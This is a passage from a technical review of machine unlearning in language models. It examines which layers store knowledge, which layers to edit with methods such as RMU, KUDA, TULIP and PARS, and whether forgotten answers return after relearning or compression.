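The boundary is the earliest layer where the graft succeeds and also succeeds at every later layer. If grafts work at layer 14, fail at 15 and 16, and work from 17 onward, the boundary is 17, because the success at 14 was probably noise. The model forms the answer up to the boundary, and the layers after it only read the answer out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well.

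Kim and colleagues measured the boundary for the 39% of answer tokens that the retrained model got wrong on its own, and found that it varied widely from token to token. An average over a set of facts, such as the peak of a causal trace, may therefore describe few of them well.

The boundary limits where the necessary knowledge can be, but doesn't locate it, because a graft replaces only the state at the current token. Suppose the MLP in block 5 adds "historical fiction" to the state at an author's name, and an attention head in block 16 copies it to the end of the prompt. The graft will fail before block 16 and succeed from that block on, although the fact came from block 5. Blocks after the boundary might also store a second copy of the fact. The experiment shows only that the model doesn't need one there.

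This also explains why a late hidden state can contain an answer that the late layers do not store. Each block only adds to the state, so once block 16 has added "historical fiction", the genre remains there unless a later block cancels it. A probe could therefore read the genre from the state after each later block. A researcher who concluded that each late layer stores the genre would be counting block 16's contribution many times.

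If a probe can recover an answer from layer 28 of an unlearned model, this suggests that some part of the network up to that layer still supplies the answer, provided the probe did not learn it from its own training data. It doesn't show that block 28 supplies it. Attention heads in GPT-2 suggest that late weights can store facts too, but reading an answer from a late layer is not evidence that the weights there store it.

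### "This layer changed, so the knowledge was there"

A layer's hidden states can change because of an edit to an earlier layer, as they do after RMU. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They then compared the features active before and after the edit. A feature is a recurring pattern that a separate, simpler model picks out of the activations. The features that disappeared were concentrated at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, though a few may only have seemed to disappear, because the separate model describes the edited Gemma less accurately than the original. Hase and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4 to 9. If the edit to Gemma was similarly early, we would expect changes in later layers, because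 their hidden states carry what earlier layers add.

A change in a layer's own weights is not much better evidence of where knowledge is stored. Researchers usually don't know which weights hold a fact, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted personal details of invented people in weights chosen beforehand. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Training on a group's data updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated all the weights.

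They then made the models forget three of the groups and checked which weights had changed. For email addresses in the model with 1 billion parameters, comparing SimNPO's changes to two weights, one that held the forgotten data and one that did not, correctly identified which was which 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten the addresses almost as well with SimNPO as with a method that was given the weights that held them. Training can evidently suppress an answer by changing weights that have little to do with storing it.

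The method that was given the data's location used plain gradient difference but trained only the weights that held the data. It necessarily scored high on the same comparison (91.5%), and it leaked the fewest addresses after later training on other people's details. SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licenses. This partly answers the pessimistic reading of Hase and colleagues, because knowing the true location can make removal more durable, even if causal tracing does not reveal it. However, the weights that held the data were scattered individually through nearly all the blocks, so Boglioni and colleagues show that unlearning changes the wrong weights, but not that it changes the wrong layers.

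If editing a chosen place changes the output as intended, that is also only weak evidence that the knowledge is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the full model for the desired behavior.

The inference that a changed block stores a fact is stronger if inserting that block alone into the original model removes the fact and leaves similar facts intact. The RMU model's three edited blocks fail this test, since none did any damage when Sharma and Trivedi inserted each one alone into the original Zephyr. A block that passes might still only relay the fact, but the original model would depend on that block to recall it.

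### "This layer did not change, so the knowledge is still there"

A block whose weights are identical before and after unlearning still stores whatever it stored before, but it may never have stored the fact. RMU leaves the weights of all the late blocks unchanged, and these blocks can produce correct answers to hazardous questions when given the original model's hidden states. This does not show that the blocks store the knowledge, because the late layers of Kim and colleagues' retrained model passed a similar test with facts that model had never learned. The corrections that used no donor are better evidence that the RMU model kept its knowledge.

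What hidden states show about stored knowledge depends largely on which token they come from. Xiang and colleagues compared states at the end of the prompt in a Qwen model and found that unlearning left them almost unchanged through the first two thirds of the layers. If the model forms its answers only in the last third, the earlier states never contained them, and their similarity is no evidence of whether unlearning removed the answers. If the answers form earlier, the similarity is better evidence that they remain, although cosine similarity can stay high when a single fact is lost. Measuring the formation–readout boundary for the same questions would show where the answers form.

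So the inference needs evidence that the layer contained the answer before unlearning. The first stage of the Unlearning Depth Score checks for this using the retrained model's states.

### "Restoring this layer restores the answer, so it stores the answer"

Recovering an answer by restoring a hidden state or some other activation doesn't show that the model stores the knowledge there. Grafting recovers the answer even in a model that has never stored it, because the restored state already contains the answer. The late MLP coefficients that Hong and colleagues restored may likewise carry an answer retrieved in much earlier layers.

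Restoring weights avoids this problem because weights are the same for every question, so they don't carry an answer computed for the current one. Even so, restoring a block may recover answers only by removing changes that interfered with knowledge stored elsewhere. Restoring the original block 6 in the RMU model recovered most of the lost answers, but so did restoring block 7 instead, so neither block can have been the only place those answers were stored.

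A failed restoration is no more conclusive, as the value vectors showed: restoring them does little if the unlearned model no longer activates them.

A retrained model would allow a better test, because it lacks the fact and has no unlearning damage to repair. In TOFU, the original and retrained models start from the same pretrained weights, so one could copy blocks from the original into the retrained model, a few at a time, and ask about authors who were left out of the retrained model's fine-tuning data. If copying blocks 4 to 8 were enough to make it name an author's genre, those blocks would have to contain something specific to that author. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the fact might be spread over more blocks than the experiment copied, or the copied blocks might depend on other changes from the original model's fine-tuning.

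## Which layers should be edited to remove knowledge?

There is no single best layer. For models with 26 to 32 layers, published recommendations range from layer 3 to the last layer. They differ partly because some researchers who unlearn "at" a layer change only that layer, while others train every layer up to it. Early and middle layers have worked better than late ones when a method trains only one block or a few adjacent ones, but late layers also do well when a loss applied there can train all the layers below as well.

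### When a layer is too early or too late

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) applied RMU, which pulls hidden states toward a random vector, at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on questions about chemistry, history and law in seven languages. Then they tried to remove the chemistry knowledge by training on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested the model in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian. Each run computed the loss at one block and changed only that block's weights. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over languages.

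| Block trained | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, training languages | History and law, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 69.3% | 51.5% |

At layer 2, RMU removed the chemistry knowledge but ruined the model in languages outside the training set. Accuracy on history and law questions in German fell from 58% to 1%. At layer 30, RMU had almost no effect, and accuracy on the English chemistry questions stayed at 86.0%.

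Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu explain this by proposing that the first layers process the surface features of each language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and the last layers turn that meaning back into the words of one language. Their method, MUTE, therefore selects layers where translations of the same question have similar hidden states (measured by CKA) and where states do not cluster by language. In Llama, it selected layers 8 to 23.

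Within that range, their rule picked layer 9 for RMU, but layer 16 did better on all three averages. They tested nothing between layers 16 and 30, so it is unclear where RMU stops working. The rule also picked layer 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM-7b1. The chosen layers, which they describe as intermediate, are early in Llama and BLOOM and just inside the late third in Qwen. The BLOOM results give little support to any choice, because average accuracy on history and law was 6.4% at the recommended layer and 6.0% at the earlier one.

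RMU's failure at layer 30 is weak evidence about where the model stores chemistry. If RMU had moved every chemistry state at that layer to its random target, the model could only have guessed the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so the training evidently didn't reach its objective. One late block may add too little to a hidden state that thirty earlier blocks have built up. SimNPO is a better test because its output-level loss doesn't require the state to reach any particular point. Training only block 30 with SimNPO still left chemistry accuracy at 68.9%.

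The SimNPO results also show that RMU caused part of the damage at layer 2. When Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu trained a single very early block with SimNPO, chemistry accuracy fell to 0.7%, while average accuracy on history and law was 55.3%, compared with 58.6% at layer 9 and 59.1% before unlearning. Changing an early block need not harm other languages. RMU may harm them because it has to separate chemistry from other subjects when the model has barely processed the text, and it has no German or Hindi examples of states to leave unchanged.

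The near-zero chemistry scores are also lower than successful unlearning should produce. Before fine-tuning on these questions, Llama averaged about 6% on them, and 12% in English. A model that had only lost what it learned in fine-tuning should return to roughly that level, so the edited models may be producing nonsense when they recognize a chemistry question.

### Choosing layers by a causal test

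Another way to choose layers is to measure which MLPs contribute most to recalling facts. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with causal tracing in *KUDA*. They score each layer by how much restoring its MLP's output raises the probability of the right answer, on average. They run this test once per model, on the 1,000 general facts that Meng and colleagues used, because other datasets gave a similar pattern of effects. They list the layers with the largest effects, start from the middle of the list, and move toward the output until more than half of a window of adjacent layers is on the list. In their main ablation, this gave layers 6 to 9.

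KUDA then changes only the value vectors in those four MLPs. Its loss is computed from the hidden state after the last of them, and decreases as that state turns away from its original direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(1 - \cos(h, h^{\text{orig}}))\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. To protect other knowledge, KUDA also removes from each update the parts that would most affect the MLP's output on text it should retain.

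When Fang and colleagues trained layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 instead, the hazardous knowledge largely remained. Training layers within the range 4 to 9 gave consistently good results. This supports using early layers for this kind of edit, but gives less support to the causal test, since any window in that range would have done about as well. Trial and error had already led to blocks 5 to 7 for RMU in Zephyr-7B. The window rule is also partly based on earlier trials, since it starts from the middle of the list because Fang and colleagues had noticed that layers at either end of the range worked less well. For Zephyr, the tracing took over two hours, compared with six minutes for one pass of unlearning.

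KUDA and RMU score nearly the same on Zephyr, with 29.9% and 29.2% on hazardous biology and 57.1% and 56.9% on MMLU. KUDA did much better than RMU on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered biology accuracy to 28.4% and kept MMLU at 68.9%, while RMU reached only 36.5% and 60.0%. The choice of layers may not explain this advantage. In a harder test with harmless biology and computing texts as the retain set, KUDA's loss without the protective projection gave an MMLU score of 52.5%, close to RMU's 51.9%. Adding the projection raised it to 55.5%.

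On the MUSE news questions, KUDA also scored far below the benchmark's retrained model, which had never seen the articles. KUDA's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.3%, compared with 33.3% for the retrained model.

The failure at layers 12 to 15 seems to conflict with RMU's success at layer 16 in Llama, but differences between the two experiments could explain this. KUDA changed only value vectors and tried to remove knowledge learned in general training, whereas the Llama experiment could change a whole block and removed answers the model had recently learned in fine-tuning.

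### Training up to a layer and editing at it

Two further studies reach opposite conclusions about early and late layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, compared layers by editing hidden states while the model was running. They used sparse autoencoders, separate models that describe a hidden state as a sum of a few recurring features. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they picked the features tied to text about cyberattacks and steered them by adding a multiple of each feature's direction $d_j$ to the state:

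$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, d_j$$

Steering at layer 3 lowered accuracy on the WMDP security questions the most among the six layers tested (3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23). The effect weakened at layers closer to the output.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, got their best results at the last layer. They add a contrastive loss to existing methods such as SimNPO. For a text to forget with average hidden state $z$, a paraphrase of it with state $z^{+}$, and a text to retain with state $r$, the loss is proportional to

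$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\cos(z, z^{+}) - \cos(z, r)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. Training on it draws the forget-set states together and pushes them away from the rest. In Llama-3.2-3B, a first stage with only this loss and a retain loss made later unlearning with ordinary SimNPO more successful. The overall score was 0.771, against 0.734 for SimNPO trained for the same total time.

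These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a loss and an activation edit at the same layer affect different blocks. A loss at layer $k$ depends on the weights of every block up to $k$, so training can change all of those blocks and none after them. An edit to the hidden state at layer $k$ affects only the later blocks. A later $k$ therefore lets a loss train more blocks but lets an activation edit affect fewer. In Gemma, for example, a steering vector at layer 3 passes through more than twenty later layers, while one at layer 23 passes through only two or three.

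Training only one block, as MUTE does, is closer to an activation edit than to training every block up to that one, because the earlier blocks stay fixed.

| Study | What changes "at layer $k$" | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the hidden state at $k$, during a run | layer 3 of 26 |
| Fang and colleagues | value vectors in four blocks ending at $k$ | layers 6 to 9 |
| Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu | the weights of block $k$ | layer 9 or 16 of 32 |
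| Tang and Khanna | all blocks up to $k$, with a second loss on the output | last layer of 32 |

This explanation is limited because having fewer layers left to run doesn't by itself make a late edit weak. A large enough change to the last hidden state could produce any answer. The strength of the steering vector relative to the hidden state also matters. Hidden states usually grow longer toward the output, so the same vector disturbs a late layer less than an early one.

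The two studies also measured different things. The layer comparison by Wang and colleagues covers only the loss of the targeted knowledge, not other damage to the model. Layer 3 could have the strongest effect because changing it disrupts almost everything, as RMU did at layer 2 of Llama. Wang and colleagues then used layer 3's features to guide a weight-editing method, which lowered accuracy on the security questions by about 3% more than RMU did. But they trained only layers 1 to 3 for both methods, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would work in other layers.

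Tang and Khanna tested the contrastive loss only within the last 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. SimNPO alone had an overall score, which combines forgetting with general ability, of 0.774. Adding the contrastive loss at the last layer raised the score to 0.813. With the loss at the fourth layer from last, the score was 0.762, compared with 0.788 at the seventh, 0.803 at the tenth and 0.795 at the thirteenth. Moving toward earlier layers, the score dropped and then mostly recovered, although they describe performance as declining.

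Editing the thirteenth layer from the end produced slightly better forgetting than editing the last layer (0.999 against 0.972). The last layer scored better overall because the model kept more of its general ability, so the result only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that knowledge is concentrated in late layers.

A cleaner experiment would vary the position of the loss and the set of trained blocks separately. It would apply the same loss at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and at each position train only that block, the four blocks ending there, or all the blocks up to it. If the loss failed at late positions only when few blocks were trained, the cause would be the number of trained blocks. If it failed there in every case, the position of the loss would itself matter.

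### A different layer for each word

All these methods use the same layer or group of layers for the whole forget set. TULIP, a method by Kim and colleagues, chooses a separate layer for each word of each answer. It aims for the formation–readout boundary, the layer after which even a model that never learned the fact can finish producing the word.

Finding that boundary exactly requires a retrained model. TULIP estimates it with the logit lens instead, as the first layer, $\hat{b}(x)$, from which the correct token $t$ ranks first and stays first. The forgetting loss at that layer is

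$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\cos^2\left(\phi(h_{\hat{b}(x)}),\, w_t\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the final normalization and $w_t$ contains the unembedding weights for the token. The loss is lowest when the two vectors are at right angles, which makes the token's logit zero if one reads it at that layer. Because of the square, a strongly negative logit costs as much as a strongly positive one, so training has no reason to push the answer far below other words.

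The gradient reaches only the blocks up to the chosen layer. But that layer can differ between words, so training on one word can disturb blocks that the model uses to read out another. TULIP therefore adds a penalty for changing hidden states on the retain set at any layer.

To test the layer choice, Kim and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B forget 10 TOFU authors by applying the same loss at one fixed layer for all words. Forgetting was best near the second-to-last layer, but still worse than when TULIP chose a layer for each word. The researchers suggest that applying the loss at a later layer trains more of the layers where answers form, but also disturbs more of the layers that only read them out. The late peak may also come partly from the loss, which relies on hidden states using the same directions for words as the unembedding. This assumption is least accurate in early layers.

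A second test moved the loss a fixed number of layers before or after each estimated boundary. Forgetting was best with no shift. Both tests come from a single run, but together they are the most direct evidence that choosing a layer for each word helps.

The main TOFU results use forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test comparing how the unlearned and retrained models rate correct and incorrect answers. A value near zero is strong evidence that the models differ, and a high value means the test found no clear difference. The table gives averages over three runs.

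| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, 10 authors | Llama-3.1-8B, 20 authors | Llama-3.2-3B, 10 authors | Llama-3.2-3B, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

LUNAR trains one MLP so that its output on questions about the material to be forgotten resembles its output on questions the model already declines to answer. TULIP leads by a wide margin on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, it narrowly leads RMU when 10 authors are to be forgotten and trails LUNAR when 20 are, though LUNAR lost more general ability there.

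In one example of what a good score can mean, the models are asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi. The original model answers "Hina Ameen". The retrained model, which was not trained on this author, gives the made-up name "Anaya Jehangir", and so does the TULIP model. NPO gives the real name without the space, and LUNAR replies that the name is not provided. TULIP's match with the retrained model is consistent with it leaving the readout intact, but NPO and SimNPO also matched the retrained model on a question about an author from Tokyo.

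TULIP reduced Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU reduced it to 45.2%. RMU was at a disadvantage because Kim and colleagues searched for its best layer only between layers 20 and 25, with target lengths between 2 and 7. Dang and colleagues had found that RMU with a target length of 6.5 stops working in Zephyr from layer 11 onward. In a similar test by Fang and colleagues, which also used a retain set close to the hazardous material, RMU reduced biology accuracy to 33.2% at about the same MMLU score.

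### Does the layer choice help other methods?

Kim and colleagues also applied the losses of four other methods at the layer that TULIP selected for each word. The results are again for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 authors, from one run.

| Method | General ability, usual form | General ability, TULIP's layers | Forget quality, usual form | Forget quality, TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
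| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

General ability improves most clearly, rising to about the level of the retrained model (0.943) for the three output-level methods. The improvements in forgetting are harder to judge. Gradient difference still fails by a wide margin, and NPO's gain of 0.15 is no larger than the variation between its ordinary runs.

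Moving an output-level loss to any earlier layer leaves the later blocks unchanged, which could preserve general ability even without choosing a layer for each word. Applying NPO at one fixed layer, such as layer 24, would show how much of the improvement comes from leaving those blocks unchanged.

TULIP's main known weakness is compression. Storing the weights in 8 bits did no harm, but with 4 bits its forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values within its group, so rounding can undo small changes. Kim and colleagues suspect that an update aimed at a single direction is too localized to survive the rounding. The other methods' scores fell less or rose, but most of those methods had forgotten little before compression.

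The evidence for TULIP also comes almost entirely from model outputs. Making a hidden state orthogonal to the vector for "fiction" does not remove everything in that state that could identify the author's genre, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether a trained probe could still find the genre. When Song and colleagues trained models to do well on a related vocabulary readout, forgotten answers became easier to recover. The same could happen with TULIP, although it leaves the answer's logit near zero at a layer where the model would normally use it.

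### Training against probes at several layers

A loss built on one fixed readout lets the model move the information to another direction. PARS, the method by Reisizadeh and colleagues, tries to prevent this with probes that keep learning during unlearning. For a chosen set of layers $P$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell \in P} \mathcal{L}_\ell\left(\theta, W_\ell^*\right)$$

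The forgetting loss is NPO. $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is a probe's error when predicting the forget-set text from layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell^*$ is the best probe for the current model. Because of the minus sign, training increases that error. If training moves an answer to a new direction, the next probe can learn to read it there, and the model has to change again.

On TOFU, PARS lowered the share of correct answers to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for SimNPO, the next best method. The margins on harder tests were small. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question and kept the best, PARS scored 73.7 and NPO 75.9, compared with 84.3 for the original model. In their introduction, they report perfect forgetting and a reduction of 82.7% on this measure, but the scores in their results table show a reduction of about 13%.

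PARS led on only some measures for the MUSE news articles. Its ordinary answers scored 40.1 for overlap with the correct ones, slightly worse than SURE's 38.7 (lower is better), and it reproduced marginally more of the article text than SURE or SAM. In the best of 64 samples, PARS scored 80.6 and the next-lowest method scored 83.3. In an attack that searches for a string of odd words to add to the prompt, PARS leaked 0.093 and SAM leaked 0.096.

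PARS scored far lower than the other methods on a measure used to guess whether a model trained on a given text. The measure compares the least expected words in a forget-set text with the model's other predictions. The original TOFU model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower as better, but a model never trained on text about the authors in the forget set would probably not assign such low probabilities to ordinary sentences about them. An outsider could also use such an extreme score to work out whom the model had been trained to forget.

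PARS gives little guidance on which layers to choose. Its probes read four layers in the second half of each model, and Reisizadeh and colleagues did not compare these with other sets. The last probe's loss can change every block up to its layer, and NPO can change the whole model. A run with a single late probe would show whether the others add anything. The extra probes take time and memory, as PARS runs about two hours longer than NPO and needs 15% to 50% more memory.

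### Do late layers block the gradient to earlier ones?

If the late layers quickly learn to suppress an answer, an output-level loss may stop changing the earlier layers that still supply it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* calls these suppressing layers "cover layers" and claims that they obstruct the gradient. Its method, KUnBR, estimates how much of the unwanted knowledge each layer holds. It then inserts the blocks that hold the most back into the original model and continues unlearning there. The original model's other layers have not learned to suppress the answer, so the gradient can reach the inserted blocks.

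The toy model with "Apple" and "Sony" shows how such an obstruction could arise. After unlearning, all three tokens have the same weight on the number that identifies the owner. Changing that number from +2 to 0 would not change any output probability, so the gradient of any output-level loss with respect to it is zero, and further training on such a loss gives no push to erase it. Restoring the original unembedding on top of the earlier layers makes the output depend on the number again, and an output-level loss can then act on it.

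The late layers can stop passing the loss's gradient back along the direction that matters even while the loss remains active. This is a different problem from having a loss that weakens as the answer becomes unlikely, as NPO's does.

Obstruction is probably only partial in real models, because late layers rarely become fully insensitive to a direction. It also doesn't always occur. In the SimNPO model that Sharma and Trivedi examined, an output-level loss had most of its effect in the first half of the network. One could test the claim by measuring how much gradient reaches each block along the directions that carry the answer, both at the start of unlearning and after the model stops giving the answer.

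Re-insertion also sets a stricter requirement for the inserted blocks, because the model around them can still answer. None of the three blocks that RMU edited in Zephyr would meet that requirement on its own. Computing the loss at an intermediate layer, as RMU and TULIP do, is a simpler way to avoid the obstruction, because the gradients never pass through the layers above.

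## Does unlearning that reaches more layers last longer?

Unlearning probably lasts longer if it removes facts from more layers, but not if it only changes more layers. In tests using facts about invented authors, models whose hidden states had lost most of the facts regained few of them after further training. Other models, which had been changed drastically in most of their layers, also didn't regain what they had forgotten, but they had lost nearly all their other abilities too. Whether unlearning survives compression seems to depend more on how much each weight changed than on how many layers changed.

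### When does a returning answer show that the model had kept it?

Further fine-tuning of an unlearned model, usually called relearning, often brings forgotten answers back. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new things, so the return of forgotten answers doesn't prove that the model had kept them. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without one class of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, at first recognized none of that class's images. After relearning, they typically recognized about 85% of them, compared with 88% for the original classifiers.

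An answer that returns after fine-tuning is evidence that the model kept the knowledge only if it returns faster than a model could learn it for the first time. The control is a model retrained without the forgotten data and then given the same fine-tuning. *UNO* (2025) applied this control to image generators, and the result depended on the dataset. After 50 training steps on handwritten digits, every unlearned generator produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained one did. On pictures of faces, every unlearned generator recovered more than the retrained one.

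In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran the control on language models using TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete more of an answer from its opening words. These are their results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three sizes of forget set.

| Model | Before relearning | After training on retained authors | After training on retained and forgotten authors |
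|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The retrained model barely improved even when the training data included the forgotten authors, so the training was too brief to teach it much. The unlearned models improved a great deal, and RMU's score nearly quadrupled even when the training data covered only the retained authors.

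Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a control that doesn't need a retrained model. They split the forgotten facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, into two groups chosen so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess the other. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. Any real improvement on the second group must come from knowledge the model had kept.

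The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from the model's general training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same fine-tuning. This overstates retention somewhat, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. For instance, if the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model that reached 88% of that score would regain about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

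Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts are harder to recover if the model learned them in a separate fine-tuning stage, as in TOFU. Tests on TOFU may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared what happens inside models that recover from unlearning and models that don't. They call forgetting reversible if brief relearning restores nearly all the accuracy on the forget set, and irreversible if a large drop remains. They call it catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set also collapses.

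The main experiments made Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. They used six methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of two retain losses, NPO with and without a retain loss, and training on random labels. Some models received a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in a row.

Unlearning a single request with gradient ascent hardly changed Yi-6B's hidden states. Their CKA similarity to the original states was nearly 1 at every layer, and the direction along which they vary most stayed almost the same, shifting slightly in the early and final layers. Relearning restored most of the lost accuracy.

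After 100 unlearning requests, how well the model's hidden states recovered depended on the learning rate. At low rates, gradient ascent ruined the model's output, but relearning mostly restored the original arrangement of its hidden states. At a rate six to ten times higher, CKA, which measures how similar the hidden states are to the original model's, fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there. Fisher information also fell by several orders of magnitude in the middle and late layers. NPO generally changed the hidden states less than gradient ascent did.

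Xu and colleagues summarize these changes in one number, the mean PCA distance. At each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's states vary most and measure how far the average state moves in that plane. They then average over the $L$ layers:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert p_\ell^{\text{new}} - p_\ell^{\text{orig}}\rVert$$

where $p_\ell$ is the average position at layer $\ell$. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, $D$ was about 10 and 12 at the two lower learning rates, and relearning brought accuracy on the forget set back to about 80%. At the highest rate, $D$ was 133 and accuracy returned to only 2%.

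The distance predicts recovery much less well across different models and methods. In another run, Yi-6B recovered to 79% from a distance of 32, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered to only 0.2% from a distance of 34. The same Llama model recovered to 73% after gradient ascent with a distance of 1.8, but to 44% after NPO with a distance of 1.3.

$D$ also doesn't measure how many layers changed, since a large shift in a few layers can give the same average as a small shift in all of them. Higher learning rates and more requests probably make the changes larger and more widespread, so these experiments can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would train a few blocks in one model and all of them in another, stop both at the same total weight change and the same degree of forgetting, and then compare how fast the answers return.

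### Why small changes can look like total forgetting

To explain the reversible cases, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as a change $E_i$ to the weights of each layer $i$. The change in the network's output is then roughly

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i (\text{effect of } E_i) + \sum_{i<j} (\text{joint effect of } E_i \text{ and } E_j) + \dots$$

A network with 32 layers has 32 single-layer effects and 496 pairwise interactions. Suppose each layer's change has a relative size of 0.1%, each interaction is the product of two changes, and all the effects add up. The single-layer effects then total about 3% and the interactions only 0.05%. If each change is 5%, the totals are 160% and 124%, so interactions between layers matter almost as much as the changes themselves. Xu and colleagues propose that forgetting is reversible while the single-layer effects dominate, and becomes irreversible when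 interactions build up across many layers.

They add that small weight changes near the output can be especially misleading. As in the toy model with "Apple" and "Sony", such changes can remove an answer without changing any earlier hidden state. Accuracy drops to zero, but a little training in the opposite direction restores it.

This shows how a small change could cause apparent forgetting, but not that it did so in these models. A small early change can affect the logits as much as a late one if later layers amplify it, and the expansion treats all layers alike. The slight dips after a single request appeared in early layers as well as final ones. Strong interactions don't in themselves make a change permanent, since undoing every weight change would restore the model exactly. Whether the forgetting lasts depends on whether brief fine-tuning can reverse it.

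### Is irreversible forgetting erasure or damage?

In the clearest irreversible cases, the models had lost far more than the knowledge in the forget set. In the table, the number before each arrow is Yi-6B's accuracy after unlearning, and the number after it is the accuracy after relearning on the forget set. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning with five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

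| Method, learning rate and requests | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent, low rate, 100 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 64.9 | 19.6 → 70.2 | 0.0 → 39.9 |
| Gradient ascent, high rate, 100 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 19.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| NPO, high rate, 100 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 | 62.2 → 51.8 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
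| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, high rate, 6 | 77.0 → 61.6 | 64.0 → 54.4 | 70.0 → 61.3 | 37.8 → 7.3 |

Gradient ascent at the high rate broke the model as a whole rather than making it forget only the selected documents. The model could no longer predict text, answer everyday questions or do arithmetic.

The last row suggests that relearning caused some of the accuracy loss. The model in that row still worked well after unlearning, but relearning lowered its accuracy on every test, including the one on the forget set it was retrained on. Xu and colleagues label the relearned models with the same learning rate as the unlearned ones, so they probably used the high rate for both unlearning and relearning. Applying the same relearning to the original model would show how much of the "irreversible" loss comes from relearning.

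Recovery in the reversible cases is also hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues don't report how well a model retrained without the forget set would predict its documents. After further training on unrelated text, a collapsed Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set rose from 0% to 66%, but much of that rise may be the return of its general ability to predict text. After further training on the forget set itself, some models scored higher than the original model, up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may improve a model's representations, but the extra training on those documents could also explain the higher scores.

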